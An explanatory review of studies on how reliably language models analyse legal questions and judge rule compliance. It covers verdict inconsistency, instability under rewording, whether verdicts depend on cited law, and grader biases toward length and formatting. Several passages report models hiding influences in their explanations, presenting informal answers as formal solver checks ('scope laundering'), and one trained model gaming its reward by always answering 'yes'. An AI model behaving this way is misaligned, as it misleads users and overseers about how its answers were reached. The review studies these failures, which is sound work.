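This table shows how often each model's overall verdict conflicted with its separate verdicts:

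| Model | Naive (%) | Encouraged (%) | Forced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 75.1 | 72.4 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.0 | 66.3 | 72.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8 | 51.2 | 47.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44.2 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6 | 41.2 | 40.0 |

Compared with the naive prompt, the forced prompt reduced inconsistency for Olmo, GPT-OSS and Luna, increased it for Muse-Glimmer and Haiku, and made no difference for Gemma. The encouraged prompt significantly reduced inconsistency for three models and didn't significantly increase it for any. Even the best combination of model and prompt was inconsistent in 38% of conversations.

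The printed reasoning suggests that the forced prompt sometimes backfired because the models reached an overall verdict before considering the individual rules. In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the AI system gives a dose and says it would probably try it. According to a summary of its reasoning, Haiku first concluded that there were no major violations and only then turned to the 57 rules, "mostly settling on 'no'". Muse-Glimmer, judging a different conversation, found no violation overall and then planned to "output all no".

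Both models seem to have reached a conclusion first and filled in the template to match, as some law students do with IRAC. They are also the two models that the forced prompt made less consistent. Two examples can't establish the cause, especially since Muse-Glimmer did look at some rules before deciding. But they suggest that asking a model to consider every element may sometimes work better than making it write a verdict under every heading.

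### More rules, more disagreement

To test the effect of the number of rules, the team drew random sets of two to 57 rules. Inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Random variation between runs explains little of this, because repeated calls disagreed much less often, at a rate that hardly changed with the number of rules. Using the median of five verdicts also gave nearly the same results as using a single verdict.

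Taking the maximum probably causes some of the growth, because one overly strict verdict makes the whole set count as violated. Suppose a model wrongly finds a violation in 2% of its separate calls, and these errors are independent. With 57 rules, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.98^{57}$, or 68%. Taking the median doesn't remove such errors if the model makes them every time.

Vague rules make false alarms more likely. A model given only the rule "Be creative" might flag a plain factual answer that nobody would want to be creative. Many of the largest shifts involved style rules, such as "Be warm" and "Be concise and conversational". For these rules, the lenient verdict may be better.

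Other evidence favours separate calls. Liao and colleagues cite RubricEval, a 2026 test of how well models check answers against a list of criteria, in which separate calls did better than a single call. Liao and colleagues also found more lenient verdicts on rules where a missed violation could be serious, including "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm".

### Should a model read the rules together?

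Lawyers have good reason to object to this test, because a model that changes its verdict after seeing the other rules may be interpreting them properly. Under the *whole-text canon* of statutory interpretation, courts read a provision in the context of the entire text. Under the *harmonious-reading canon*, they prefer interpretations that make provisions compatible.

In Mara's case, if a template asked separately about the rule that a late landlord must repay and left out the exception, the model would wrongly order repayment even to a tenant who never gave an address. The team partly avoided this problem by including any other rules that the rule explicitly mentions, along with any rules about priority.

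Liao and colleagues reply that the law usually handles such interactions explicitly, through the text of statutes or an established hierarchy. For example, the US Constitution provides that federal law overrides conflicting state law. But in a judge model, one rule can weaken another without anyone deciding that it should. The team thinks rule writers should state which rules take priority.

This reply overstates how explicit the law is. Statutes often don't specify how their provisions fit together, which is why courts need the canons. But a court normally gives reasons for reading one section in the light of another, and an appeal court can review those reasons. GPT-OSS's note on the drink-driving reply doesn't cite any other rule that would excuse it, so harmonious reading doesn't seem to explain that change.

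The team also tested an explicit hierarchy by adding the Model Spec's five levels of authority to the prompt and explaining that higher rules override lower ones. Inconsistency fell for three models, rose for two and didn't change significantly for one. Even when the team counted missed violations only for the highest-level rules, every model was inconsistent in at least 20% of conversations.

### Training the judge and rewriting the rules

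Because the prompts were unreliable, the team trained Gemma-4-31B to make its overall verdicts agree with its separate ones. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. The reward for an answer increased with the likelihood that it matched the most severe of the original model's separate verdicts.

On conversations not used in training, Gemma's inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. About 36% of its verdicts on the full set of rules changed, compared with 3.7% of its verdicts on rules judged separately. When judging the full set, it also reasoned at greater length (about 2,200 tokens, up from 1,600) and examined individual rules in more depth, which fits the idea that it had been checking them too quickly.

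A model can also become more consistent by learning a bad shortcut. When the team trained the smaller Qwen3-8B in the same way, its inconsistency fell substantially, but it then answered "yes" to the overall question almost every time. With so many rules, at least one separate verdict is usually "yes", so a model can earn most of the reward by always answering "yes", regardless of the conversation. Gemma continued to use all three answers.

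In its other approach, the team kept the judge fixed and rewrote the rules. In their program, RuleForge, one AI agent looks for conversations where different interpretations of the rules lead to different verdicts, and another edits the rules to reduce those differences. A penalty discourages edits that change the rules' intent. For instance, "Be warm" became an instruction to sound friendly and empathetic, except when users ask for a different tone or persona.

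Rewriting a rule to make it clearer can make verdicts more consistent but also change what the rule requires. With the two best rewrites, verdicts went from inconsistent to consistent in 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations, and from consistent to inconsistent in about 4%. Both rewrites added rules about priority. In one, the judge should resolve conflicts by following this order: "prioritize the user's explicit prompt instructions, then safety and legal rules". This seems to conflict with the original Model Spec, whose highest-level rules users cannot override. RuleForge nevertheless did not penalize the rewrite, and the team accepted it as a valid reading of the simplified list, which had no hierarchy.

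Lawyers can write better template questions about section 12. One question could cover both whether the landlord missed the deadline and whether the tenant gave a written address, so that the exception is always included. Someone would still have to check that the questions match the statute.

### The same legal question twenty times

A model can also contradict itself when nothing in the prompt changes. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested this with 500 questions based on US federal appeals cases in which one judge dissented. Each question gives the facts in three paragraphs and each side's best arguments in one more. The model must think step by step and decide which side should win.

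They asked each of three models every question 20 times, with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. They called a model unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers favoured a different side from the rest.

| Model | Unstable questions (%) | Agreement with the court (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4 | 46.4 |

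The reasoning model o1, with its temperature fixed at 1, was unstable on 14 of 50 questions (28%). All these models are old now, and even for them the percentages somewhat overstate the problem a typical user would encounter. A question counts as unstable if 19 answers favour one side and one favours the other, but two of those answers picked at random would conflict only 10% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini had many questions with splits close to this.

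The models were mostly unstable on different questions, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain the instability. All three were unstable on only 24 questions, though that is about twice as many as chance would predict. Claude gave contradictory answers far less often than GPT-4o, but the two matched the courts' decisions about equally often, and only slightly more often than a coin toss would.

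A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found none of the analyses unsound, though they weighed the arguments differently. In a free speech case, for instance, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, which reasonable lawyers could disagree about. The real judges had disagreed too. But a lawyer who asked the model only once would get a lengthy analysis for one side, often with headings, and no sign that the next run might favour the other.

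Newer models had similar problems. *Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025) ran each legal task 1,000 times on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Answers to multiple-choice questions about legal knowledge were consistent at least 97% of the time. Consistency in both reasoning and outcome ranged from 62% to 92% on simpler legal analysis and from 17% to 61% on complex analysis. The total of 12,000 tests implies only a handful of different tasks, so the results may not apply to legal work in general.

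### The same question in different words

Rewording can change answers too, as can moving the options in a multiple-choice question. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes. In one example, a contractor's policy covers "landscaping", and the question is whether that includes installing an in-ground trampoline. The team asked each question in nine ways. Some only changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", while others asked whether the model disagreed that the contractor was *not* covered.

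One team found that slight changes to the format of a question could lead a model to very different conclusions. The test was severe because it included double negatives, which also confuse people, and because the team read the answer from the model's first word, before it could write any analysis. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) used a less demanding test, in which rewording changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, depending on the model.

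Small changes to a rule's wording can matter as much as changes to the question. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which an AI agent tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the terms of service. Claude Haiku judged this unsafe when the rule used "must not", but safe when it used "is prohibited from". Someone who paraphrases a statute for a template could introduce the same kind of change without noticing.

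Running the same prompt several times won't reveal this sensitivity to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 model judges on reworded and identical requests. On all four tasks, verdicts agreed less when the request was reworded than when it was repeated unchanged. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) found that a judge can become more stable over repeated calls while becoming less stable under rewording.

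### Do templates make answers steadier?

None of these studies counts how many verdicts change when models answer the same legal questions many times, with and without a staged prompt. The closest comparison comes from outside law. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran 12 model judges five times each with a basic prompt, a prompt with detailed criteria and a chain-of-thought prompt. Agreement between runs was at least 95.54% for every combination of model and prompt, which left the detailed prompts little room to improve it, and the type of prompt changed it by no more than 0.37%.

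Sriram and colleagues report that their best combinations of model and structured legal prompt were stable over repeated runs, but their statistics describe the spread of scores, not whether individual answers changed.

A model can fill in the same format differently from one run to the next. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted the legal issues from 50 court judgments and put them into a fixed structure. In two runs with the same prompts, settings and random seed, it divided only 30 of the judgments into the same issues, and the F1 score for agreement on issues was 78.3%. The two runs agreed with each other about as closely as the model agreed with a human expert, so some of the variation may reflect uncertainty about where one issue ends and another begins.

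National Law Review recommends splitting a task into separate prompts, which might help. But the simpler tasks in its test had fewer and shorter parts, so they were easier as well as smaller. Splitting also doesn't remove the variation in each part, which adds up over several parts as errors did when models compared precedents. A model may also answer a question differently when it is asked separately than when it is part of a longer prompt, as the 57-rule test showed.

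In the Brazilian bar exam test, where some smaller models lost right answers when given extra guidance, Calais and colleagues also calculated *stable accuracy*, which counts a question only if the model answers it correctly without help and at every later stage of guidance. Mid-sized models scored up to 30 points lower on this measure, even though average accuracy rose as the team added guidance. Some drop is inevitable because a model has more chances to fail when it must answer correctly at every stage.

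Even if a template made answers more consistent, a lawyer would still need to know whether they were right. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on 30 questions about contracts, asking each question 12 times under varying conditions. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all 12 times on 25 of the questions, but four of those 25 answers were wrong.

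## Whether the verdict depends on the law the analysis cites

A model can cite section 12, explain it correctly and give Mara the same answer on every run, even if the section had no effect on that answer. Reading the analysis more closely won't reveal this. Researchers test for faithfulness by changing something in the prompt or the written reasoning and checking whether the verdict changes as it should.

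### The same facts under a different article

The most direct legal test is *Cited but Not Consulted*, which a team at Lexsi Labs published in 2026. The team illustrates it with an invented case in which prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. A model must decide whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. It then gets the same facts with a question about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. Reading the letters looks like a breach of Article 8 but not of Article 3, so a model that applies the article in question should change its verdict.

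If the model found a violation both times, it might have decided that the prison behaved badly and then written this up under whichever article the prompt mentioned.

The team ran the test on real material from four datasets. They used "authority" loosely, to cover subject areas and contract terms as well as articles and precedents.

| Dataset | What the model decides | Example of a swap | Verdicts that changed (%) |
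|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | Whether a state violated an article of the Convention | Article 8 → Article 3 | 31.0–65.5 |
| SCOTUS | Whether a US Supreme Court case belongs to a subject area | Criminal procedure → economic activity | 30.0–76.7 |
| ContractNLI | Whether a confidentiality agreement contains an obligation | Notice of compelled disclosure → no solicitation | 43.3–50.0 |
| CaseHOLD | Which of five holdings belongs to a cited precedent | The precedent's name → "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7 |

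The ranges cover seven open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) with 8 to 70 billion parameters, though the team ran the largest only on the ECHR and SCOTUS tests. Each model judged 30 cases per swap. The team prompted the models to reason step by step and to name the legal test, statute, precedent or clause they relied on. The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of outputs. The team concludes that naming an authority is poor evidence that the verdict depends on it.

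### When the verdict should stay the same

The contrast between those two sets of percentages exaggerates the problem, because an unchanged verdict is often right. If an applicant's complaint has no merit, the answer is "no violation" under both articles. In ContractNLI, the correct answers to the two questions differ for only 12 of the 30 contracts. A perfect model would therefore change its verdict for 40% of the contracts, and all six models tested on this dataset changed theirs more often than that.

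We can use the published percentages to work out how often each model changed its verdict when it should have and when it shouldn't have. Some totals are lower because a model didn't always give a clear verdict.

| Model | Changed when the answers differ | Changed when the answers are the same |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 of 12 | 6 of 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 10 | 7 of 15 |
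| Llama-3-8B | 7 of 11 | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Legal-Δ-14B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |

On the contracts where the verdict should change, it did so 50% to 66.7% of the time. This sounds like a serious failure, but ordinary mistakes could explain it. Suppose a model always consults the clause in question and misjudges one clause in four. Its two verdicts differ in the right places if it judges both clauses correctly, and they also differ if it gets both wrong:

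$$0.75^2+0.25^2=62.5\%$$

The same model would change its verdict in 37.5% of the cases where it shouldn't. Both figures are close to the actual results. The models' accuracy on this dataset was 57.7% to 76.7%. The ContractNLI test therefore gives little reason to think the models ignored the clauses.

The evidence from court cases is stronger. The team drew new ECHR and SCOTUS samples in which the correct answers to the original and replacement questions always differ. Five models changed 21.4% to 53.3% of their ECHR verdicts and 33.3% to 66.7% of their SCOTUS verdicts. Qwen3-8B was correct on 88.9% of its original ECHR cases, so by the calculation above it should have changed about 80% of its verdicts on the new sample, but it changed 48.1%. All five models fell short of the expected rate on both datasets. The new cases may have been harder, and the models may have been less accurate on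 the replacement question, but something other than the named authority seems to have often decided the verdict.

The cited authority had some influence on the verdict. Rewording the ECHR question without changing its meaning altered 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, whereas swapping Article 8 for Article 3 altered 31.0% to 58.6% for the same five models. Replacing the article with an invented authority changed 10.0% to 51.7% of ECHR verdicts. That result is hard to interpret as a measure of random instability, because a model that identifies the article as non-existent should change every "violation" to "no violation", since nobody can violate it.

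All these figures are rough because each comparison has only 30 cases. Llama-3.1-8B's 58.6% has a 95% interval from 41.4% to 75.9%, and most of the differences between models could be due to chance. Llama-3.3-70B changed 40.0% of its ECHR verdicts, no more than the smaller models, so size alone didn't solve the problem there. Legal training didn't clearly help either. The team's rebuilt version of a model trained with LegalΔ, a method that rewards reasoning that adds information, changed its ECHR verdict in only two more cases than the general model it was built on.

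### A citation the model can do without

The CaseHOLD test altered only the precedent's name. The rest of the extract and the five possible holdings stayed the same, so the correct holding did too, and a perfect reader would never change its answer. Qwen3-8B never changed its answer, and no model changed more than 21.7% of its answers. Although this result looks the worst, the low rates aren't evidence that the models ignored the law.

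The Lexsi team accepts that the citation may be redundant, because the surrounding text may be enough to identify the holding. It treats CaseHOLD as supporting evidence that models don't need the name of a case. That is fair, but lawyers often don't need the name either, since anyone who knew what a precedent decided could apply it correctly even if the case were renamed "Doe v. Roe".

### What a filled "Rule" heading is worth

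Every prompt in the experiment required the model to name an authority. Without a comparison prompt that omitted this requirement, the results can't show whether a template makes a verdict more or less dependent on the law. They do show that a reader can infer little from seeing the right article under "Rule", because the models usually named the authority in their opening sentence, as the prompt told them to, whether or not it affected the verdict.

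The team also tried to find out when each model's verdict became fixed. At the end of every sentence, it used the model's internal state to estimate which verdict the model was heading towards. It counted the model as committed from the earliest sentence after which this estimate no longer changed. If a model had committed before first mentioning the law, that would have resembled the student habit of choosing a conclusion and then making the analysis fit.

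No ECHR output showed this pattern, but the test was unlikely to detect it because the models named the article in the first sentence and the first estimate came at the end of that sentence. In the Article 8 test, the models named the article again after committing in 20% to 70% of cases. This doesn't settle the question either, since a model could keep using an article without repeating its name.

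A small test from August 2026 gives some evidence that the order of an analysis can matter. Kang and colleagues trained small models to analyse criminal cases in four steps. For the test, legal collaborators changed one fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury, so that the correct outcome also changed. A model trained on explanations that worked forward to the outcome updated its verdicts markedly more often than one trained on explanations that began with the answer. However, a model could pass this test by inferring the verdict from the facts without using the steps in between.

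### Changing the checklist after the model has filled it in

Researchers can test whether a verdict depends on those intermediate steps by editing them. Suppose a model has filled in a template for Mara's case, answering "yes" for both the late list and the written address. A lawyer changes the second answer to "no" and asks the model for its verdict again. The exception now applies, so the verdict should become "the landlord may keep the $400".

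Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 12 models in *Breaking the Chain*, though none of the tasks was legal. In one task, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by filling in a true-or-false checklist, and the grade is the number of items marked true. Qwen3-8B marked seven of eight items true for one student and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one "true" to "false", the model correctly gave a 6.

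The other tasks were to check a claim using a list of yes-or-no questions, to check a statement against a table, and to predict the output of a short program by tracing each step. In all four, the intermediate structure completely determines the right final answer. If $\hat m_i$ is the model's own checklist, $C(\hat m_i)$ the answer it implies and $\hat y_i$ the model's actual answer, a model counts as strongly faithful on a case only if

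$$C(\hat m_i)=\hat y_i \quad\text{and}\quad C(m_i^*)=\hat y_i^*$$

where the stars mark the edited checklist and the new answer. The table shows how often the three largest models met the first condition alone, and then both.

| Model | Chemistry grades (%) | Claims (%) | Tables (%) | Programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 85 → 75 | 85 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 66 → 24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 → 64 | 81 → 59 | 47 → 35 | 60 → 43 |
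| Qwen3-235B | 83 → 70 | 45 → 10 | 66 → 56 | 74 → 16 |

The chemistry scores held up relatively well, probably because a model can't easily guess the grade without counting the items. A model can often judge a claim or work out what a program does from the original question, so it needs its intermediate steps less. Mara's case is more like these last two tasks, because a model can reach a verdict from the facts and section 12 without a checklist.

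Ignoring an edit can also be reasonable. In the facts, Mara texted her address, so a model told that she gave no written address might trust the facts over the checklist. Somov and colleagues therefore told two smaller models that someone might have altered the checklist and that they should give it priority. The strongest version called the checklist "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". For Qwen3-8B, this raised strong faithfulness on chemistry grades from 52% to 63% but lowered it on claims from 31% to 21%. For Llama-3.1-8B, strong faithfulness fell on grades and rose on claims.

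Models also followed false edits to a correct checklist more readily than corrections to a wrong one. A lawyer who corrects an error under one heading may therefore find that the model doesn't revise its conclusion to match, so it would be safer to check the resulting conclusion separately.

Results were much better when the model passed its checklist to a tool that calculated the answer. The drop after editing then shrank to less than 3 percentage points in most of the combinations tested. Sadowski and Chudziak's hearsay template has the same advantage because a logic program combines the model's findings. The verdict then has to follow from the findings, but the findings may still not depend on the law the model cites for them. The models in the editing test had any built-in reasoning mode switched off, so recent reasoning models might do better.

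### Reasons that don't prove the answer

Another approach is to ask whether the stated reasons would prove the verdict if they were true. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 610 pairs of contract clauses and statements, using confidentiality agreements from ContractNLI. A clause $P$ *entails* a statement $H$ when $P$ and not-$H$ can't both be true, and *contradicts* it when $P$ and $H$ can't both be true. Every other pair is *neutral*.

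Many inferences that lawyers would accept fail this strict test. For example, one clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most readers would conclude that it covers spoken information, but a formal proof also needs the premise that speech is a form of disclosure. When the team relabelled part of the dataset under the strict definition, it moved 71 pairs from "entailed" to "neutral". Two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels, which suggests the boundary was difficult for people too.

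The team tested five models in four ways. The simple prompt contained the annotation guidelines and asked for a label. The structured prompt told the model to find the relevant clauses, match their terms and translate everything into formal logic before choosing a label. In the third condition, the model wrote the logical formulas and reported what a *solver*, a program that checks whether formulas can all be true together, would conclude. In the fourth, a real solver checked the formulas.

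| Model | Simple prompt (%) | Structured prompt (%) | Model reports solver's result (%) | Real solver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that adding structure improves accuracy, but their structured prompt scored below the simple one for all five models. Asking the model to report the solver's result beat the simple prompt for only three of the five. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the structured prompt, because the simple prompt included the rules that the annotators used to choose the labels. Even so, the results don't support a general claim that structure helps.

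The models often reported that a clause entailed or contradicted a statement when the real solver, given the same formulas, found the pair neutral. This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate fell to 28.6% after excluding formulas the solver couldn't process. The models had reached their answers informally but presented them as the result of a formal check, which Wang and colleagues call "scope laundering".

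Yet for every model, these reports matched the human labels more often than the real solver's results did. Some formulas were faulty, and a model can fill in a missing premise without stating it, which a solver can't do. The model's answer may therefore be better than the reasons given for it. But in a dispute, the unstated premise may be what the other side wants to contest, and a lawyer who believed a formal check had taken place would have less reason to look for it.

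### Influences that explanations leave out

These legal results fit a longer line of research into unfaithful chains of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the options in multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter for new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers.

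Reasoning models disclose such influences more often, but still leave many out. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, and another to the model itself in an earlier conversation. The hints changed the models' answers to the suggested option 10,276 times. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. The average was 35.5% for the hint about an earlier conversation.

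Using a different grading method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The hints were also more explicit than in an earlier study, which may be why DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them 74.8% of the time, compared with 39% in that study.

Young also searched the models' thinking text and final answers for keywords related to the hints. About 87.5% of the influenced responses mentioned the hint in the thinking text, but only about 28.6% did so in the final answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Keyword counts are crude, but a user who reads only the finished analysis would evidently miss many influences that the model had written down. In a legal prompt, a remark such as "our senior partner thinks the tenant will lose" could affect the verdict in the same way without being mentioned under the IRAC headings.

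In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted a flawed argument at the start of the thinking text of 12 open reasoning models and let each model continue. A response counted as faithful only if the model changed its reasoning or its answer because of the argument and the whole text was consistent, with no unexplained reversals. The average faithfulness rate was 70.2% for legal multiple-choice questions, the highest of seven tasks, compared with 28.1% for mathematics and 50.3% overall.

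This measure counts a model as faithful only if its answer changes, so a model that follows a flawed argument to the wrong answer scores better than one that points out the flaw and keeps its original answer. Part of the legal score may therefore reflect how easily a plausible legal argument can change a model's answer.

Han and colleagues also found that training can reduce faithfulness. Reinforcement learning after supervised training, with rewards mainly for format and correct answers, lowered the faithful share from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) used a different measure on mathematical problems and questions that require several linked facts. It found only a weak or inconsistent relationship between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers, so a correct answer is not strong evidence that the reasoning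 was faithful.

### Does it matter if the reasons are sound?

A lawyer might reply that how the model reached its answer doesn't matter. If every line of the analysis matches section 12 and the facts, the landlord must repay the $400, even if the model started from an assumption that tenants usually win. Anyone can check the statute and count the days. An unfaithful explanation can still be sound, and it can show the reader everything they need to check to confirm the verdict.

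Legal decisions are held to a similar standard. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on legal search systems, stresses that these decisions must include reasons and that their legitimacy depends on others being able to reconstruct the reasoning and the authority behind them. That authority comes from official acts, such as passing a statute, and an explanation of a model's internal workings cannot replace it.

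Raina and colleagues took a similar view when they graded GPT-5.4's analyses of freedom of expression cases. They assessed only the finished analysis and compared the hidden reasoning to a student's notes in an exam or a court's private deliberations. They also couldn't reliably assess the hidden reasoning, because OpenAI doesn't release the full text and the summary it can provide was empty for half the answers written without prescribed steps.

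The reply works best for questions like Mara's, where the law settles the result and a reader can check each step. It is weaker where sound arguments exist on both sides, as in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's federal appeals cases, where models could argue acceptably for either side. If a hidden preference for employers or for the government decided a model's verdicts in such cases, each analysis could pass review while the verdicts as a whole were biased.

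Barez and colleagues make a similar point about medicine. When a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases but gives a textbook explanation, the explanation can help a doctor verify the diagnosis, but it may also encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors. They reject the defence that people rationalise too, partly because we can often check a person's account against documents and other evidence, while many users of AI accept a chain of thought without such checks.

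Even in a case with a clear answer, a sound analysis is a poor predictor of how the model will decide the next case. If the model said "yes" to Mara because tenants usually win, her lawyer can still safely use the analysis after checking it. But for the same reason, the model might also order repayment from a landlord who sent the list on day 20, which would be the wrong verdict.

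## How to measure a gain in reliability apart from fluency

Only a close reading can show whether an analysis is sound, and most studies rely on lawyers or a model judge to do it. If those graders favour well-organised text, a template will raise scores whether or not it improves the legal reasoning. Researchers should therefore check graders for this bias before using them to test a template.

### How well models recognise the better answer

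Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LegalRewardBench*, tested model judges on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions. About 30 models wrote the answers. Legal annotators wrote a rubric for each question, a program or a model scored the answers against it, and a person checked which answer was better. The team kept only the pairs where the person agreed with the automatic score. A judge that guessed at random would pick the better answer half the time.

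The best judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 86.9% of the time. All five judges in this table did better when the team also gave them a reference answer:

| Judge | No reference (%) | With reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 79.3 |

Thinking before answering evidently helps a judge much less than knowing the right answer. Across five models, its effect ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 1.7. The team suggests that thinking helps a judge see past surface fluency, but gains this small are weak evidence for that.

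Asking the judges to write their own rubrics didn't reliably help either. Four of the five judges changed by less than 1.5 points, and Kimi K2.5 lost almost 9. The team thinks these rubrics were too generic because they used criteria such as clarity and completeness. A template could easily satisfy such criteria without improving the legal analysis.

The scores may also overstate the judges' ability, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would probably beat 50%. The better answers in LegalRewardBench were a third longer on average than the worse ones, and almost twice as long for questions about the outcome of a case.

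A judge that is wrong 13% of the time can still be useful for testing a template if its mistakes are random, since they mostly make a real difference harder to detect. But if it tends to err in favour of text with headings, the template can appear to improve reliability when it doesn't.

### Length, headings and jargon

Human graders have similar weaknesses. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, reports that human grades rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon. Graders also disagree with one another. When 17 US law professors graded the same essays in 1968, the reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, against 0.96 for the average of all 17. Averaging removes individual quirks but not a preference for long answers that all the graders share.

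Longer answers can also be better. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that wrote longer answers scored higher on an automatic measure of correctness, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Across individual answers, the correlation was only 0.21. A longer reply to Mara may be better because it covers the exception, and penalising length would then lower the template's score for an improvement it was meant to produce.

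Comparing answers with padded versions and with versions missing some content can separate a judge's preference for length from its preference for completeness. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of model judges outside law, made both comparisons. Three judges favoured the padded text, while Claude slightly favoured the original. All four chose the complete answer over the shortened one at least 88% of the time, so even the judges that favoured padding could usually detect missing content.

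The evidence on headings also comes from outside law. In the roughly 137,000 comparisons from a French chatbot site analyzed in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), people tended to vote for answers with more formatting. Accounting for length and language reduced the estimated effect from 20.4% to 11.0%. Small differences in length can also affect judgments. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), model judges chose the longer summary about 74% of the time when they had a preference, though the average gap was only 13 or 14 words.

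The Polish procurement exam shows how badly a model grader can misjudge legal substance. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, GPT-4o received the official criteria and the correct legal analysis and graded the three judgments that the examining committee had failed.

| Judgment written by | Substance, out of 90: committee / GPT-4o | Language, out of 10: committee / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 / 80 | 7 / 8 |
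| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 / 82 | 7 / 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 / 77 | 3 / 8 |

GPT-4o gave each judgment 28 out of 30 points for its use of legal provisions, where the committee had given zero. GPT-4o is an old model and three texts are a tiny sample, but the model had both a rubric and a reference, so supplying them doesn't guarantee sound grading.

Combining several model judges may not help if they make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three judges was less accurate than the best single judge on every set of answers. The median also repeated all 83 confident errors that another grading system made.

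Lawyers can instead compare two answers side by side. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys grade work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality in *JudgmentBench*. The attorneys' choices between pairs had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for their rubric scores. Choosing between pairs also took less than half as long as scoring with a rubric.

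Nagl points out that the prompts changed every aspect of quality together, so this case for comparing pairs may be weaker than it looks. The better versions may have been better written as well as better reasoned. A template may improve only the writing, and we can't tell from a lawyer's overall preference whether the writing or the reasoning improved.

### Answering without the question

Multiple-choice tests avoid grader bias, but a model can do surprisingly well on them without using the law or the facts. Molfetta and colleagues removed the questions from standard legal and medical tests and showed the models only the four options, so guessing would score 25%.

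| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | GPT-OSS 120B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Law, full question | 87.3 | 77.6 |
| Law, options only | 65.4 | 59.8 |
| Medicine, full question | 91.7 | 90.1 |
| Medicine, options only | 52.2 | 48.3 |

In international law, Gemini scored 84.3% without seeing the questions and 90.1% with them. The wrong options may have sounded less plausible than the right ones, or the model may have recognised the tests, which have been public for years. A high score is therefore weak evidence of legal reasoning, though this doesn't prove that a model ignores the question when it has one.

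The team also replaced the right option with "None of the provided options is correct". On the legal tests, Gemini then scored 51.8% and GPT-OSS 46.4%, lower than with the options alone. Reluctance to choose "none" may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because on the medical tests the same models scored 62.7% and 70.7%, well above their options-only results.

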